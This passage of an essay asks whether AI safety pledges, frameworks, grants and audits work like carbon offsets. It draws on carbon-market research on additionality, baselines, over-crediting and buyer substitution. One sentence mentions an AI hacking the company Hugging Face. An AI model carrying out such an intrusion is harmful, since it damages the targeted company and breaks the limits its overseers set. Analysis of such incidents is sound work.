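# Can AI Safety Commitments Become Offsets That Replace Real Risk Reduction?

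## What an offset is, and when a safety measure works like one

A carbon offset is a cut in greenhouse gas emissions that one party makes and another counts against its own emissions. In Carbon Brief's example, an airline can pay to protect a patch of Amazon rainforest and claim that this cancels out some of its pollution. Critics of such deals object that nobody was going to cut the forest down anyway, and that the airline, having paid, feels free to go on burning fuel.

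Critics of the AI industry now say much the same about AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They criticize the measures that developers cite as evidence of care: voluntary pledges, safety frameworks, money for safety research, and third-party audits. In a safety framework, a developer sets out which model capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. In a third-party audit, an outside body assesses a developer's models or safeguards. Only some of these measures work much like offsets.

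### How a carbon offset works

In 1987, Applied Energy Services, an American power producer, funded the world's first carbon offset project. Working with the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, it paid for trees in Guatemala to make up for the emissions of its new coal-fired plant in Connecticut. According to *Project-Based Carbon Credit Markets* (Broekhoff, Conley and Patnaik, 2026), $2 million paid for 52 million trees to offset 15 million tons of carbon dioxide, which works out to about 13 cents a ton.

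Such deals now mostly run through a market. A crediting program, which may be a UN body, a government or a private organization, certifies a project and issues one credit for each ton the project avoids or removes. A registry holds the credits. A buyer who wants to count one "retires" it, after which nobody can trade or claim it again.

*The Additionality Double Standard* (Salzman and Weisbach, 2024) works through the arithmetic of an offset under a legal limit. A government caps an industry's emissions at 100 tons. One company pays a landowner outside the industry to cut 5 tons so that it may emit 5 tons more. The industry now emits 105 tons, and the landowner's cut brings the net total back to 100. But if the landowner would have made the cut anyway, the payment hasn't reduced the landowner's emissions, and the atmosphere gets 5 extra tons.

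A reduction is additional if it would not have happened without the payment or pledge credited with it. A project that was already profitable fails this test, and so does one that the law requires. The rule that excludes legally required projects is called regulatory surplus. Research funded by an AI safety grant is additional only if it would not have happened without the grant.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the measure, so every credit depends on an estimate of it, called a baseline. Baselines can be badly wrong. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, set targets relative to emissions in 1990, just before the Soviet economy collapsed. Russia and Ukraine could therefore sell a large surplus of credits for reductions that climate policy had not caused, as Broekhoff and colleagues recount.

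The baseline for AI safety is the work a developer would do anyway for its own reasons, and developers would do some. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the developer invests in safety for profit. The economic model leaves out catastrophic risk. Companies also have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts. So a promise to stop a chatbot from embarrassing its corporate customers probably adds little, but a promise to test whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons might add a good deal. The baseline can also change over time. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026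 forum post, argues that developers gained stronger commercial reasons to spend on safety after an AI hacked the company Hugging Face. A grant for work that they would soon do themselves now adds less.

Over-crediting means claiming more reduction than a measure achieved, because of a false baseline or bad measurement. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) divide the reduction achieved by the reduction claimed to get an offset achievement ratio, which they put below 16% for the projects they covered. An AI developer over-credits when it presents its whole safety budget as the result of a pledge, though most of the spending came before the pledge.

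Harm can also move instead of disappearing, which is called leakage. For example, a landowner spares one forest and loggers clear the one next door. In AI, leakage happens when a developer holds back a risky model and loses the customers to a less careful rival.

Permanence means that the reduction lasts. A planted forest may burn, which carbon traders call a reversal. ICVCM, a council that sets standards for the voluntary carbon market, allows a risk of reversal in *The Core Carbon Principles* only if someone has arranged to compensate for it. A developer that withdraws a safety promise has no obligation to replace it.

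Double counting comes in three forms: two credits for the same ton, two uses of the same credit, and a credit for an emissions cut that somebody else also claims. The third has the clearest parallel in AI safety, since a company and a government institute could each report the same round of model testing as its own contribution.

### Quality and substitution

All these tests concern quality, meaning how much a measure reduces risk compared with how much it appears to. Neither the buyer nor the seller of a carbon offset has much reason to check its quality. As Salzman and Weisbach point out, a seller can charge less for an emissions cut it was going to make anyway, and the buyer likes the lower price.

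Critics often combine this complaint with a second one, substitution, in which somebody exchanges the measure for more risk or for less regulation. Salzman and Weisbach describe the worry that offsets let polluters keep polluting as "unrelated to the quality of the offset". They are right to separate the two, because a perfect credit can still delay a company's own cuts, and a worthless one delays nothing if nobody relies on it.

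In AI, the exchange can happen in several ways. The simplest is crowding out, where a company does less safety work because outsiders are doing it. Another is risk compensation, where people take more risk because a safety improvement has made each step seem safer, as drivers are said to have done when cars became safer. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that makes models more reliable, may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable and so perhaps more dangerous models.

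Trammell also has a simple model of the effect. Outsiders do some amount of safety work, and a developer then decides how far to push capabilities. More capability brings more benefit if all goes well but lowers the chance of survival, and safety work makes that chance fall more slowly. If the developer thinks a world without AI is no better than a catastrophe, it uses the entire safety gain to add capability, and the chance of survival stays the same. If it thinks a world without AI is better than a catastrophe, which is the likelier view, safety work can lower the chance of survival. The developer leaves the technology alone while it is too dangerous to be worth using, and everyone lives. Safety work can make the technology worth using despite the remaining risk. Aircraft are an example, since hardly anyone would fly if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes.

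These results depend on the assumption that the benefits of capability have no ceiling. If there is a ceiling, further safety work eventually helps, as it did in aviation. Trammell takes no position on how large the effect is for AI.

A safety measure might also displace regulation. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a 2026 post by an advisor to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that organizations that test AI models from outside have this effect. It says their results matter only if a law restrains dangerous systems, and that testing draws effort away from passing one. A commenter replied that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting laws passed, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Neither side shows what lawmakers would have done without the tests. The post on equilibrium adds that even effective safety work may weaken the case for regulation by preventing the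 visible accidents that would have prompted it.

### The accounting

Quality and substitution fit into one line:

*Net change in risk = extra risk the measure excuses − (reduction claimed × share achieved)*

Suppose a company claims that a measure removes 100 units of risk, but it really removes 40. If somebody then uses the measure as a reason not to prevent 100 units that they would otherwise have prevented, risk rises by 60. If nobody does, risk falls by 40, and the company has merely exaggerated. The same measure does net harm only when more than 40 units go unprevented because of it. So a weak measure does net harm only through substitution, if substitution includes risk compensation.

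Under a legal cap on carbon, the rules fix how much extra pollution a credit excuses. A company that buys 5 tons of credits may emit 5 more tons, so the amount excused equals the reduction claimed, and the net effect depends only on the quality of the credits. No rule grants an AI developer a set amount of extra risk in return for a pledge. A pledge might excuse no extra risk, or it might excuse much more than the reduction it claims, if a modest pledge prevents a strong law.

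Salzman and Weisbach would disagree with part of this. Environmental law professors told them that a useless offset lets someone pollute, while a useless subsidy, such as a tax credit for low-income housing that developers would have built anyway, only wastes money. Salzman and Weisbach think the difference is mostly framing, since society gets less than it hoped for either way. They imagine a developer who gentrifies a neighborhood and points to subsidized apartments as compensation, even though the developer would have built them regardless. But this example seems to support the professors' distinction, because the housing credit only wastes money until someone uses it to excuse a loss, which is when it starts to behave like a bad offset. The same is true of a research grant.

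*General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (Globus-Harris and Karney, 2026) models an economy in which only the government buys offsets, so no polluter can use them to justify its emissions. In a large set of its numerical cases, emissions fall by less than the credited amount. Under certain conditions they rise, even though every offset is real and additional by the usual project-level tests, because the payments change prices throughout the economy. A safety tool that made AI cheaper to deploy could conceivably have a similar effect. The formula still works if the share achieved includes these side effects, but the share can then be negative.

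### Where the comparison strains

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a ton saved in Guatemala makes up for a ton emitted in Connecticut. Risk has no common unit like the ton, so a lower chance that a chatbot helps someone make a pathogen does not obviously cancel a higher chance that a developer loses control of a system. Different people may also bear the two risks.

Philosophers debate that last point even for carbon offsets. Barry and Cullity's *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* defends the view that some kinds of offsetting leave the emitter imposing no risk at all. Orri Stefánsson had objected that the people harmed by the emissions may not be the people helped by the offset. Barry and Cullity answer that an act that might change who suffers need not worsen anyone's prospects. An AI developer could use that defense only if its good deeds reduced the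 risk to the same people its models put at risk.

Counting effort instead of risk doesn't avoid the problem. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes letting developers exclude pure safety work when they report the resources used to develop a model, but notes that this work can't be cleanly separated from work that also makes the model more capable.

There is also no registry that issues safety credits and retires them after use, so a developer can cite the same research team to a legislature one year and to investors the next. Few AI companies claim to be "risk neutral", whereas more than 5,000 companies have promised net zero emissions. When an exchange does take place, it is usually unspoken, so outsiders have to infer it from what the company or the lawmakers did next.

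Some safety measures reduce risk at the source, so they aren't offsets. A developer that trains its own model to refuse criminal requests is like a power plant that burns less coal. The safeguard may be weak, and it may invite risk compensation, but the developer isn't making up for harm in one place by doing good in another.

Donations and research grants are the closest to literal offsets. The money reduces risk somewhere outside the donor's own products, and some people give expressly to make up for work on AI capabilities. Pledges and audits are more like carbon certificates, because they reduce little risk by themselves and their value depends on whether what they certify is true. Safety frameworks are mostly like pledges, since they promise future reductions in risk from the developer's own products. It is still unclear how much such promises achieve, and the *International AI Safety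 Report 2026* finds limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of the safety measures that leading developers have voluntarily adopted.

### The older charge of safetywashing

*Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the word for misleadingly presenting oneself or one's projects as more helpful to AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) than they are, though one commenter remembered hearing it in AI ethics circles in 2018. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which the post illustrates with a two-acre butterfly preserve in California. The oil company Chevron reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. According to the post, greenwashing often does some good. For example, hotel signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed probably help the environment slightly.

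Ren and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *Safetywashing*, gave the word a narrower, measurable sense. They compared dozens of models' scores on AI safety benchmarks, which are standardized tests, with the models' general capabilities, and found that scores on many of the benchmarks rise with capability. A developer can therefore build a more capable model and report its higher safety score as progress in safety. The improvement isn't additional, in the sense used for offsets, because it would have come with the extra capability anyway.

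Both versions of the charge are about appearances. The offset comparison adds the question of what someone got in return, and it makes motives much less important. A sincere donor may do net harm if making a grant convinces her that it's fine to build something dangerous, while a cynical company does a little good if its publicity stunt funds one useful experiment and isn't used to excuse anything.

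Judging a particular measure requires answering six questions. The first five establish how much risk the measure removed. The sixth is usually the hardest to answer because this kind of exchange leaves no record.

1. What did the company or donor claim?
2. What would have happened anyway?
3. What did the measure achieve?
4. Did the gain last?
5. Did the risk move somewhere else?
6. What did anyone exchange the measure for?

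## How carbon market studies measure whether a credit is real

Researchers estimate a baseline by finding a close approximation of what would have happened without the project, such as similar forests outside it or the same factory during months when it could not earn credits. The offset achievement ratio puts the results on a common scale.

Probst and colleagues base their estimate of under 16% on 14 studies of 2,346 projects. They started from almost 65,000 search results and kept only research that measured projects against a credible comparison. They also used 51 studies of similar work that earned no credits to help explain the results, but left these out of the calculation. The project types in the estimate had received 972 million credits, about a fifth of all the credits issued by the main programs.

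### How the ratio works

The full formula is:

*Offset achievement ratio = additionality × (baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage) ÷ credits issued*

Suppose a developer gives out efficient cookstoves and receives 500 credits. With their old stoves, the households would have emitted 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide. With the new ones they emit 700, but emissions elsewhere rise by 50 tons, perhaps because firewood gets cheaper and the neighbors burn more. That leaves a reduction of 250 tons. If a fifth of it would have happened without the credits, additionality is 0.8 and the project achieved a reduction of 200 tons. The ratio of achieved reductions to credits is 200 divided by 500, or 40%.

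Most studies measure only some of these terms. For example, the wind power research covers only additionality, while the main cookstove study leaves out additionality and leakage. Probst and colleagues average the results for each type of project, giving more weight to projects with more credits.

| Project type | Ratio | What researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% | Waste gas when factories could and could not earn more credits by producing it |
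| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Protected forests and similar forests outside the projects |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial greenhouse gas | 16% | Waste gas before and during crediting, along with standard values |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers' assumptions and published research, plus one randomized trial |
| Wind power in China | 0% | Finances of wind farms with and without credits |
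| Improved forest management in the US | 0% | Enrolled forests and similar forests |

Of the 972 million credits, 812 million probably represent no real reduction, which is more than Germany emits in a year. (The other 160 million make up 16.5% of the total, so "less than 16%" is very slightly too harsh.)

Probst and colleagues entered zero for wind power and forest management because researchers found no statistically significant effect, meaning none they could distinguish from chance. The true effect could be small and positive. On the other hand, the ratio leaves out permanence and double counting, and Probst and colleagues expect that including them would lower it further. Several co-authors of the review also wrote studies that it relies on.

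### Why audits did not catch the errors

Projects have to pass a third-party audit before they receive credits. But an auditor checks a project against the crediting program's rules, and the rules were often the problem. Developers also usually choose and pay the auditor.

Much of the over-crediting comes from adverse selection, in which a program attracts people who have to change least to qualify. Under California's rules for forest projects, the baseline is often the regional average of carbon per hectare for that type of forest. If the average is 100 tons and a landowner's forest already holds 130, the landowner can earn credits for the difference without changing anything. A study of 90 American projects found that loggers had been taking less wood from the enrolled land than from average land for decades before the projects began.

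Developers also have a lot of freedom to choose favorable data and assumptions. To earn credits for protecting a rainforest, a developer has to predict how much of it people would otherwise have cleared. The prediction is based on past clearing in a reference area that the developer selects, so choosing a heavily logged area raises the predicted loss. Developers can also exaggerate the carbon in the trees. In a sample of 12 forest projects, their estimates were 23% to 30% above the values in the scientific literature. Probst and colleagues left this error out of their ratio.

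Even independent researchers find forest baselines hard to estimate. Two teams assessed the same 26 projects and estimated the achieved share at 10.5% and 18.5%. Their scores for individual projects agreed only moderately. Both results suggest heavy over-crediting, but neither is precise enough to show what any one forest achieved.

Other errors come from unsuitable methods. Most cookstove programs rely to some extent on occasional surveys, and families may give the answer they think the developer wants. In a randomized trial in India, researchers gave 96 households a new stove and compared them with 91 that got none. They found no significant difference in how much wood the two groups burned. Four in ten families with a new stove kept using the old one too, and the researchers suspect that some families cooked larger meals. Metering the stove or its fuel directly carries the lowest risk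 of over-crediting.

Some methods rewarded pollution. Destroying the waste gas HFC-23 normally earns a factory nothing, so few would do it without credits or a legal requirement, and additionality is high. But the credits were so valuable that some factories produced extra gas to destroy. Two of them made less waste gas during periods when they could not claim credits. At two SF6 projects in Russia, waste gas production was up to 85 times the standard values.

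### Wind farms that did not need the money

The two HFC-23 factories earned their credits through the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN program under the Kyoto Protocol that let richer countries count emissions cuts they paid for in poorer ones. To qualify, the developer of a wind farm calculated the farm's rate of return with and without income from credits. If the credits lifted the return above a benchmark, the farm counted as additional. The authorities had no way to verify the figures.

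*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) tests additionality without estimating profits. It compares an Indian wind farm that received credits with one built without them in the same state and year. The farm without credits was evidently worth building without them. The comparison covers size, wind and distance to the electricity grid, because larger farms spread fixed planning costs over more turbines, windier farms generate more power, and farms near the grid need less cable. If the farm with credits is at least as good in all three respects, it should have been at least as profitable before counting the credits, so its developer would very likely have built it anyway.

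Comparing farms within the same state and year matters because state governments set the price of wind power and national tax breaks changed over time. Farms without carbon credits still received these prices and tax breaks, so they were unsubsidized only in the sense that they had no credits to sell.

For example, developers built two wind farms ten miles apart in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2011. The 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi received credits. The 7.5-megawatt farm at Surajbari was built without them, even though its site was expected to yield about 5% less power per megawatt and was 3 miles farther from a substation. If Surajbari was worth building without credits, Jangi surely would have been too.

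Here is an invented example with four farms, all from the same state and year:

| Farm | Credits | Capacity | Average output as a share of capacity | Distance to grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 50 megawatts | 20% | 3 miles |
| B | 30,000 | 40 megawatts | 15% | 2 miles |
| C | 20,000 | 20 megawatts | 20% | 4 miles |
| D | None | 25 megawatts | 16% | 5 miles |

Farm A is better than farm D on every measure, so it did not need its credits. B has less wind than D, and C is smaller, so the comparison doesn't show whether either needed its credits. At least 50,000 of the 100,000 credits (50%) therefore fail the additionality test. The true share could be as high as 100%, since B and C may also have been profitable without credits. If there were also a farm E without credits, with 30 megawatts, an average output of 14% and a distance of 6 miles, B would be better than E on every measure.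 B's credits would then fail too, raising the minimum to 80%.

Calel and colleagues applied the method to 1,346 Indian wind farms, 476 of which had credits. They found that 257 of the 476 would very likely have been built without credits, and that these farms received 52% of the approved credits. Handing out credits at random would have worked better, since fewer went to such farms in 996 of 1,000 simulated lotteries. Calel and colleagues think this happened partly because the Indian authorities wanted projects that contributed as much as possible to development. Those were often large farms in good locations, which were also the farms that least needed help.

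The method would mislead if the farms with credits had hidden costs that made them less profitable than they looked. Calel and colleagues checked this with about 200 approved projects that they could not match to a finished wind farm. If developers abandoned these projects because they were unprofitable, and the method works, few should look better than the farms that went ahead without credits. Only 6.8% did, compared with 54% of the finished farms that had credits. Calel and colleagues also tried a much stricter rule, which counts a farm's credits as wasted only if the farm is twice as large, twice as windy and half as far from the grid as one without credits. This lowered their estimate of wasted credits from about 27 million to a little over 5 million.

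A developer might also have built a farm without credits but made it smaller. The Surajbari farm is evidence that 7.5 megawatts could cover its costs, but concluding that someone would have built all 91.8 megawatts at Jangi requires a further assumption. When Calel and colleagues allow for smaller farms, the wasted credits fall to about 8 million out of 53 million. So the 52% is a minimum only if developers would have built the farms at full size. That is plausible because larger wind farms tend to be more profitable, though land and capital can limit their size.

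If polluters used the 27 million credits to exceed their limits, they emitted about 27 million extra tons of carbon dioxide. The other farms could in theory have made up for this, but only if each of their credits represented a reduction of 2.12 tons instead of one. Calel and colleagues calculate that those farms would need to have caused the construction of half of all the Indian wind capacity built outside the program.

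Calel and colleagues chose India because experts had expected credits to do well there. At the turn of the century the country had almost no wind power, and high up-front costs seemed to be the main obstacle. Earlier researchers had tended to look for bad credits where they were most likely to find them. Calel and colleagues also extend their result to the whole UN program and estimate 6.1 billion extra tons worldwide. That figure is much less certain, because it assumes the same rate of wasted credits for dams and factories as for Indian wind farms, and Probst and colleagues found large differences between project types.

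### Whether better rules would help

People have warned about these faults for more than two decades. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) reviews the literature and concludes that many of the problems are probably "intractable". The Clean Development Mechanism had stricter oversight than any other offset program of its time, with several stages of approval. Yet a 2016 analysis for the European Commission found that 85% of the projects it examined were unlikely to produce reductions that were both additional and correctly measured. California then designed its own program to avoid those problems, but researchers found large-scale over-crediting there too.

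Romm and colleagues cite research on Chinese manufacturers in which adverse selection could persist even when regulators measured the technical side of a project almost perfectly. A regulator can measure a factory's emissions but can't know every reason for the company's decision to invest, such as the value of good publicity.

Bad projects that one certifier rejects can also go to another. As renewable energy got cheaper, most new renewable projects no longer needed credits, and in 2019 the two largest certifiers, Verra and Gold Standard, stopped accepting new grid-connected renewable projects in richer countries. They kept issuing credits for existing projects, and other certifiers accepted new ones. In 2024, two members of ICVCM's expert panel resigned because the council had endorsed methods for forest credits that they considered too weak.

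Romm and colleagues think that carefully run cookstove projects and landfill gas capture could still be made to work with better tools and conservative accounting. Their review draws on Probst and colleagues' estimates, so it does not independently confirm them. It adds a history of attempted reforms, which makes it hard to believe that another set of rules will fix forest protection or wind power. The projects that look fixable are easier to check because an outsider can put a meter on a stove or a gas pipe, while no instrument records how many trees a landowner would otherwise have cut down.

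### Are offsets held to a double standard?

Salzman and Weisbach reply that every subsidy has an additionality problem. Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, covers many who could have bought insurance themselves. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 provided $369 billion for climate and energy over ten years, and its most expensive provisions don't require recipients to prove that the money changed what they did. Governments seldom ask for such proof case by case, though people who receive unemployment insurance have to show that they are looking for work.

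The law professors' distinction between offsets and subsidies can determine whether a program lowers or raises emissions. Suppose a program pays for 1,000 tons of reductions and only 160 tons are real. If the program is an ordinary subsidy, it wastes most of its money, but emissions still fall by 160 tons. If it sells the reductions as offsets to companies under a legal cap, the buyers emit an extra 1,000 tons and total emissions rise by 840. A subsidy lowers emissions if any of the reductions are real, but offsets avoid raising emissions only if all of them are. Calel and colleagues make the same distinction.

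The stricter standard therefore seems fair wherever a buyer uses the credit to pollute more, though researchers disagree about how often buyers outside legal caps do this. But Salzman and Weisbach are right that abolishing offsets would not solve the problem, because a government that pays landowners to store carbon also has to work out which of them would have done it for free. Some companies now call their payments contributions and no longer subtract them from their own emissions. In that case, a weak project is a poor use of money, as it would be under any other subsidy.

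Salzman and Weisbach concede that tolerating false credits, as many subsidy programs do, would fail for offsets because almost any forest or farm could claim to be storing carbon. They would rather base payment on rough indicators that the seller can't manipulate, such as whether a forest is in a region where deforestation is a serious risk. For the same reason, they criticize Verra's use of the regulatory surplus rule, which they think invites weaker regulation.

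Another option is to require more than one ton per credit. American regulators already do this with wetlands, where a developer who fills in 10 acres may have to pay for 20 or 30 acres elsewhere. If half of all credits are false, a buyer could pay for two tons and count one. At an achievement ratio of 16%, the buyer would have to pay for a little over six. But this doesn't work for types of projects that achieve nothing, and it may make adverse selection worse. Sellers would earn less for each real ton, which could drive away landowners who would have to give up logging income, while those who never planned to log could still accept almost any price.

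### Tests for an AI safety measure

These studies' methods are more useful for assessing AI safety commitments than the 16% figure, which measures only carbon projects. The figure is an average over six kinds of project, one of which scored 68% while two scored zero, so a different mix would have given a different number. Nobody has assembled a comparable sample of AI safety measures, and AI risk has no unit that can be counted the way tons of carbon dioxide can.

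A study could start by comparing companies that signed a pledge with companies that did not. Suppose that a year after a pledge, signers follow 7 out of 10 recommended safety practices on average, and non-signers follow 4. The difference of three may not all be due to the pledge, because careful companies may be the most likely to sign, just as owners of lightly logged forests were the most likely to enroll. The study therefore also needs to look at what both groups did before the pledge.

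Suppose signers followed four practices before the pledge and non-signers followed two. Signers then adopted three more and non-signers two more, which suggests that the pledge added only one. If the signers claim all three, their achievement ratio is about 33%. This estimate assumes that the two groups would have improved at the same pace without the pledge. It also counts every practice equally, though practices may differ a great deal in how much risk they remove.

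The wind farm method can also be adapted to AI pledges. If a small developer that signed nothing tests its models for help with biological weapons, a richer signer under more public pressure would probably have run similar tests without the pledge. This evidence is weaker than it was in India, because economists have good reasons to think that a bigger, windier wind farm is more profitable, but nobody has an equally reliable ranking of AI companies by their willingness to pay for safety. A rich company may also have more to lose from a bad test result. Finding no such small developer doesn't show that the pledge worked, just as the method doesn't show that the credits from farms B and C are real.

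Sometimes researchers cannot find a comparison group. Calel and colleagues considered studying China but could not identify any wind farms there without credits, although another team did make a comparison. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and if they all sign the same pledge, researchers will have to rely on changes over time.

A before-and-after comparison needs several years of records from before the commitment, because a developer could let its testing lapse and then restore it as part of the commitment. HFC-23 factories similarly made more waste gas when they could earn money by destroying it. It also helps to examine a period when the pledge did not apply, such as the release of a model that fell outside its terms. If the developer tested that model just as thoroughly, the pledge probably wasn't the reason for the testing. Records of when testers had access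 to a model, and for how long, are better evidence than a questionnaire, just as a meter on a stove is better evidence of its use than a survey.

Finally, the size of a claimed reduction can depend on who chose the baseline. An AI company that says a safeguard cut dangerous answers by 90% may be comparing the model with, perhaps, the same model with every protection removed. If the company would never have released that version, most of the 90% may not be additional, and the safeguards on its previous model might be a fairer baseline. An outsider could recalculate the reduction with several reasonable baselines. If it is large only with the one the company picked, it may be a product of that choice, as it may be when a forest developer picks the reference area.

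## Whether buying carbon credits replaces a buyer's own cuts

The achievement ratio measures what happens at the forest or the wind farm, but not whether buyers cut their own emissions less after paying for cuts elsewhere. Studies of this substitution among households and large companies have found mixed results.

### Households that paid to offset their electricity

In 2007 the California utility PG&E launched ClimateSmart, a program that promised to offset all the emissions from a customer's electricity use. Members paid an extra quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which averaged $1.35 a month. *Does Absolution Promote Sin?* (Harding and Rapson, 2018) compared the bills of 748 households that joined with those of 13,449 that never did. Because households joined in different months, Harding and Rapson could separate the effect of joining from the effects of weather and season.

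Households used 1.8% more electricity in the month they joined. In a month-by-month analysis, the increase was about 3% and lasted roughly six months, after which the estimates were too imprecise to be useful. Averaged over the whole period after joining, the increase was 0.6%, which could easily be chance.

Harding and Rapson explain the rise with a simple economic model. A household that worries about the climate behaves as if electricity cost more than the price on the bill. If the price is 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and guilt acts like an extra cent, the household uses electricity only when a kilowatt-hour is worth at least 16 cents to it. Joining raises the price to 15.25 cents but removes the guilt, so the household uses more. A two-cent fee would have reduced its use. The billing data also fit moral licensing, a related idea from psychology that people who have done something good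 feel freer to do something bad.

But joining may not have caused the increase. A household might have signed up because it felt bad about its plans to install air conditioning, and Harding and Rapson say they can't rule this out. Electricity use had also fallen by about 4% in the six months before households joined. Harding and Rapson think these households had been trying to save energy and stopped once they had offsets. They may be right, but a 3% rise after a 4% fall leaves use slightly below where it started, and some households might have stopped saving energy even without offsets. The first-month result is also borderline. They call it significant at the 5% level in their text but mark it at the 10% level in their table.

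Even if the offsets caused the full 3% rise in electricity use, the effect on emissions would depend almost entirely on the quality of the offsets. A typical member used about 600 kilowatt-hours a month before joining, so a 3% rise adds 18 kilowatt-hours. The program charged by the kilowatt-hour, so it promised to offset those 18 as well.

| Share of the offset that is real | Net monthly emissions, in kilowatt-hours' worth | Change from before joining |
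|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −600 |
| 16% | 519 | −81 |
| 3% | 599 | About zero |
| 0% | 618 | +18 |

A rise in electricity use of this size causes net harm only if less than about 3% of the offset is real. Harding and Rapson report that people generally regarded ClimateSmart's projects as very high quality. But some of the money funded reduced logging in Northern California, and Probst and colleagues found no significant benefit from American forest management projects. If a project achieved nothing, any extra electricity use increased emissions.

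### What large companies do

Lauer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation?*, reviewed the research on companies for the consulting arm of the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group that has criticized offsetting, funded the review. Lauer and colleagues point out that buying credits could lead a company to cut its own emissions less or more, depending on what it would have done without credits.

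Suppose a company emits 100 tons a year and has promised to cut 40. If credits count toward the promise and cost less than new equipment, the company may cut 10 tons and buy credits for 30, so the credits replace 30 tons of its own cuts. A company with a fixed climate budget faces a similar choice, because it can't spend the same dollar on both credits and equipment.

But another company might refuse to set any target unless it could use credits. Once it has a target, it has to pay for each ton it emits over the target, so it will make any cut that costs less than a credit. Credits then lead to more cuts, though probably not many, since most cuts cost more than credits. A third company might promise to cut 60 tons instead of 40 because credits are available. If it buys 20 credits, its own cuts stay at 40 tons, and if it buys 30, they fall to 30.

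Stolz and Probst (2025), in *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies*, looked for the net effect of buying credits in 89 multinational oil and gas companies, carmakers and airlines, which together used about a quarter of the voluntary credits retired in 2022. They found no significant relationship between the number of credits a company retired and the change in its direct emissions since 2017, after allowing for revenue, industry and home continent. They also found no significant relationship between credits and the ambition of a company's targets, which they measured against scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius.

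The five biggest users of carbon credits spent an average of about 1% as much on credits as on capital investment. Putting all of that money into their own cuts instead would have raised their investment by only about 1% on average. Many companies also pass the cost of credits on to customers, in which case the money doesn't come out of the investment budget. So credits are unlikely to divert much money from cleaner equipment at most of these companies.

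Where credits count toward a target, low spending on them is weaker evidence against substitution, because credits are so cheap that a company could spend very little and still avoid a large obligation. *Carbon Offsets* (Kim, Li and Wu, 2025) reports average costs of about $4 per ton for credits and $159 per ton for internal cuts. The real gap is smaller, because the paper divides the cost of an investment by a single year's emissions savings. Over 20 years of use, the same equipment would cut emissions at around $8 per ton. Stolz and Probst provide better evidence against substitution, having found no difference in emissions or targets.

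They did find signs of substitution at a few companies. At Shell, Eni and Inpex, credits competed with other ways of meeting climate targets. At Delta Air Lines and easyJet, credits competed for money with the airlines' own emissions cuts.

A sample of 89 companies is also too small to rule out a modest effect. Stolz and Probst compared companies with each other rather than following each one over time, so they could not remove lasting differences between companies. If managers who care about the climate both buy more credits and make more cuts, the average could hide substitution. The emissions data cover companies' own operations and the energy they buy, but not the fuel that motorists burn, which matters a great deal for oil companies and carmakers. The companies also reported the figures themselves, and not all had them audited. Such reports can be incomplete. In another study that Lauer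 and colleagues cite, only 64% of 204 known credit buyers had disclosed their purchases to CDP, the nonprofit that collects most of this data.

### The claim that buyers cut faster

People who work in the carbon market often argue that buyers of credits do more than other companies to cut their own emissions. *The companies not buying carbon credits are the ones we should worry about*, an opinion piece on the sustainability news site Trellis, says buyers "aren't using credits as a substitute for action" and cites data showing that substantial users of credits cut their emissions about twice as fast as non-users.

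Several industry studies find that companies that buy carbon credits cut their own emissions faster than companies that don't. Sylvera, a company that rates carbon credits, studied 102 large companies from 2013 to 2021. Buyers cut their emissions by 6.2% a year and non-buyers by 3.4%. MSCI, a financial data company, found a similar gap among more than 4,000 companies, and heavier users of credits cut faster than lighter users.

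Lauer and colleagues do not dispute the gap in these data, but they give several reasons to doubt that credits caused it. A bank might cut its emissions quickly by changing its electricity contract and also buy credits because it has few emissions left to cover. A steelmaker might find both much harder. Pressure from customers and investors, or a company's climate targets, can also lead it to both cut emissions and buy credits. MSCI found significant gaps within some industries, including finance and materials, so the mix of industries can't be the whole explanation. But the gap was not significant in many others, and in transportation it was slightly reversed.

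Some of the reported cuts may also be mainly changes in accounting. A company can lower its reported emissions from electricity by buying renewable energy certificates, whatever power it uses. Sylvera included some figures calculated this way, and the companies that buy certificates may well be the ones that buy carbon credits.

The review isn't neutral, both because of its funding and because Stolz, whose study it treats as the strongest of the group, commented on a draft. But Lauer and colleagues criticize that study too, and they conclude that nobody has measured the causal effect in either direction. They doubt that anyone could do so reliably with the existing data, partly because CDP doesn't record whether a company's credits can count toward its target. Their interviews with three large companies and three market intermediaries suggested that credits compete more with a company's own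 cuts when they do count toward its target.

### Which companies choose credits

Kim and colleagues, in a paper revised in 2026, used a change in company ratings to study why companies choose carbon credits. At the end of 2018, Sustainalytics, which rates companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues, changed its method. Companies moved up or down their industry rankings by an average of 20 percentiles, though they had not suddenly changed themselves. Those that dropped lost some investors and gained a reason to look greener.

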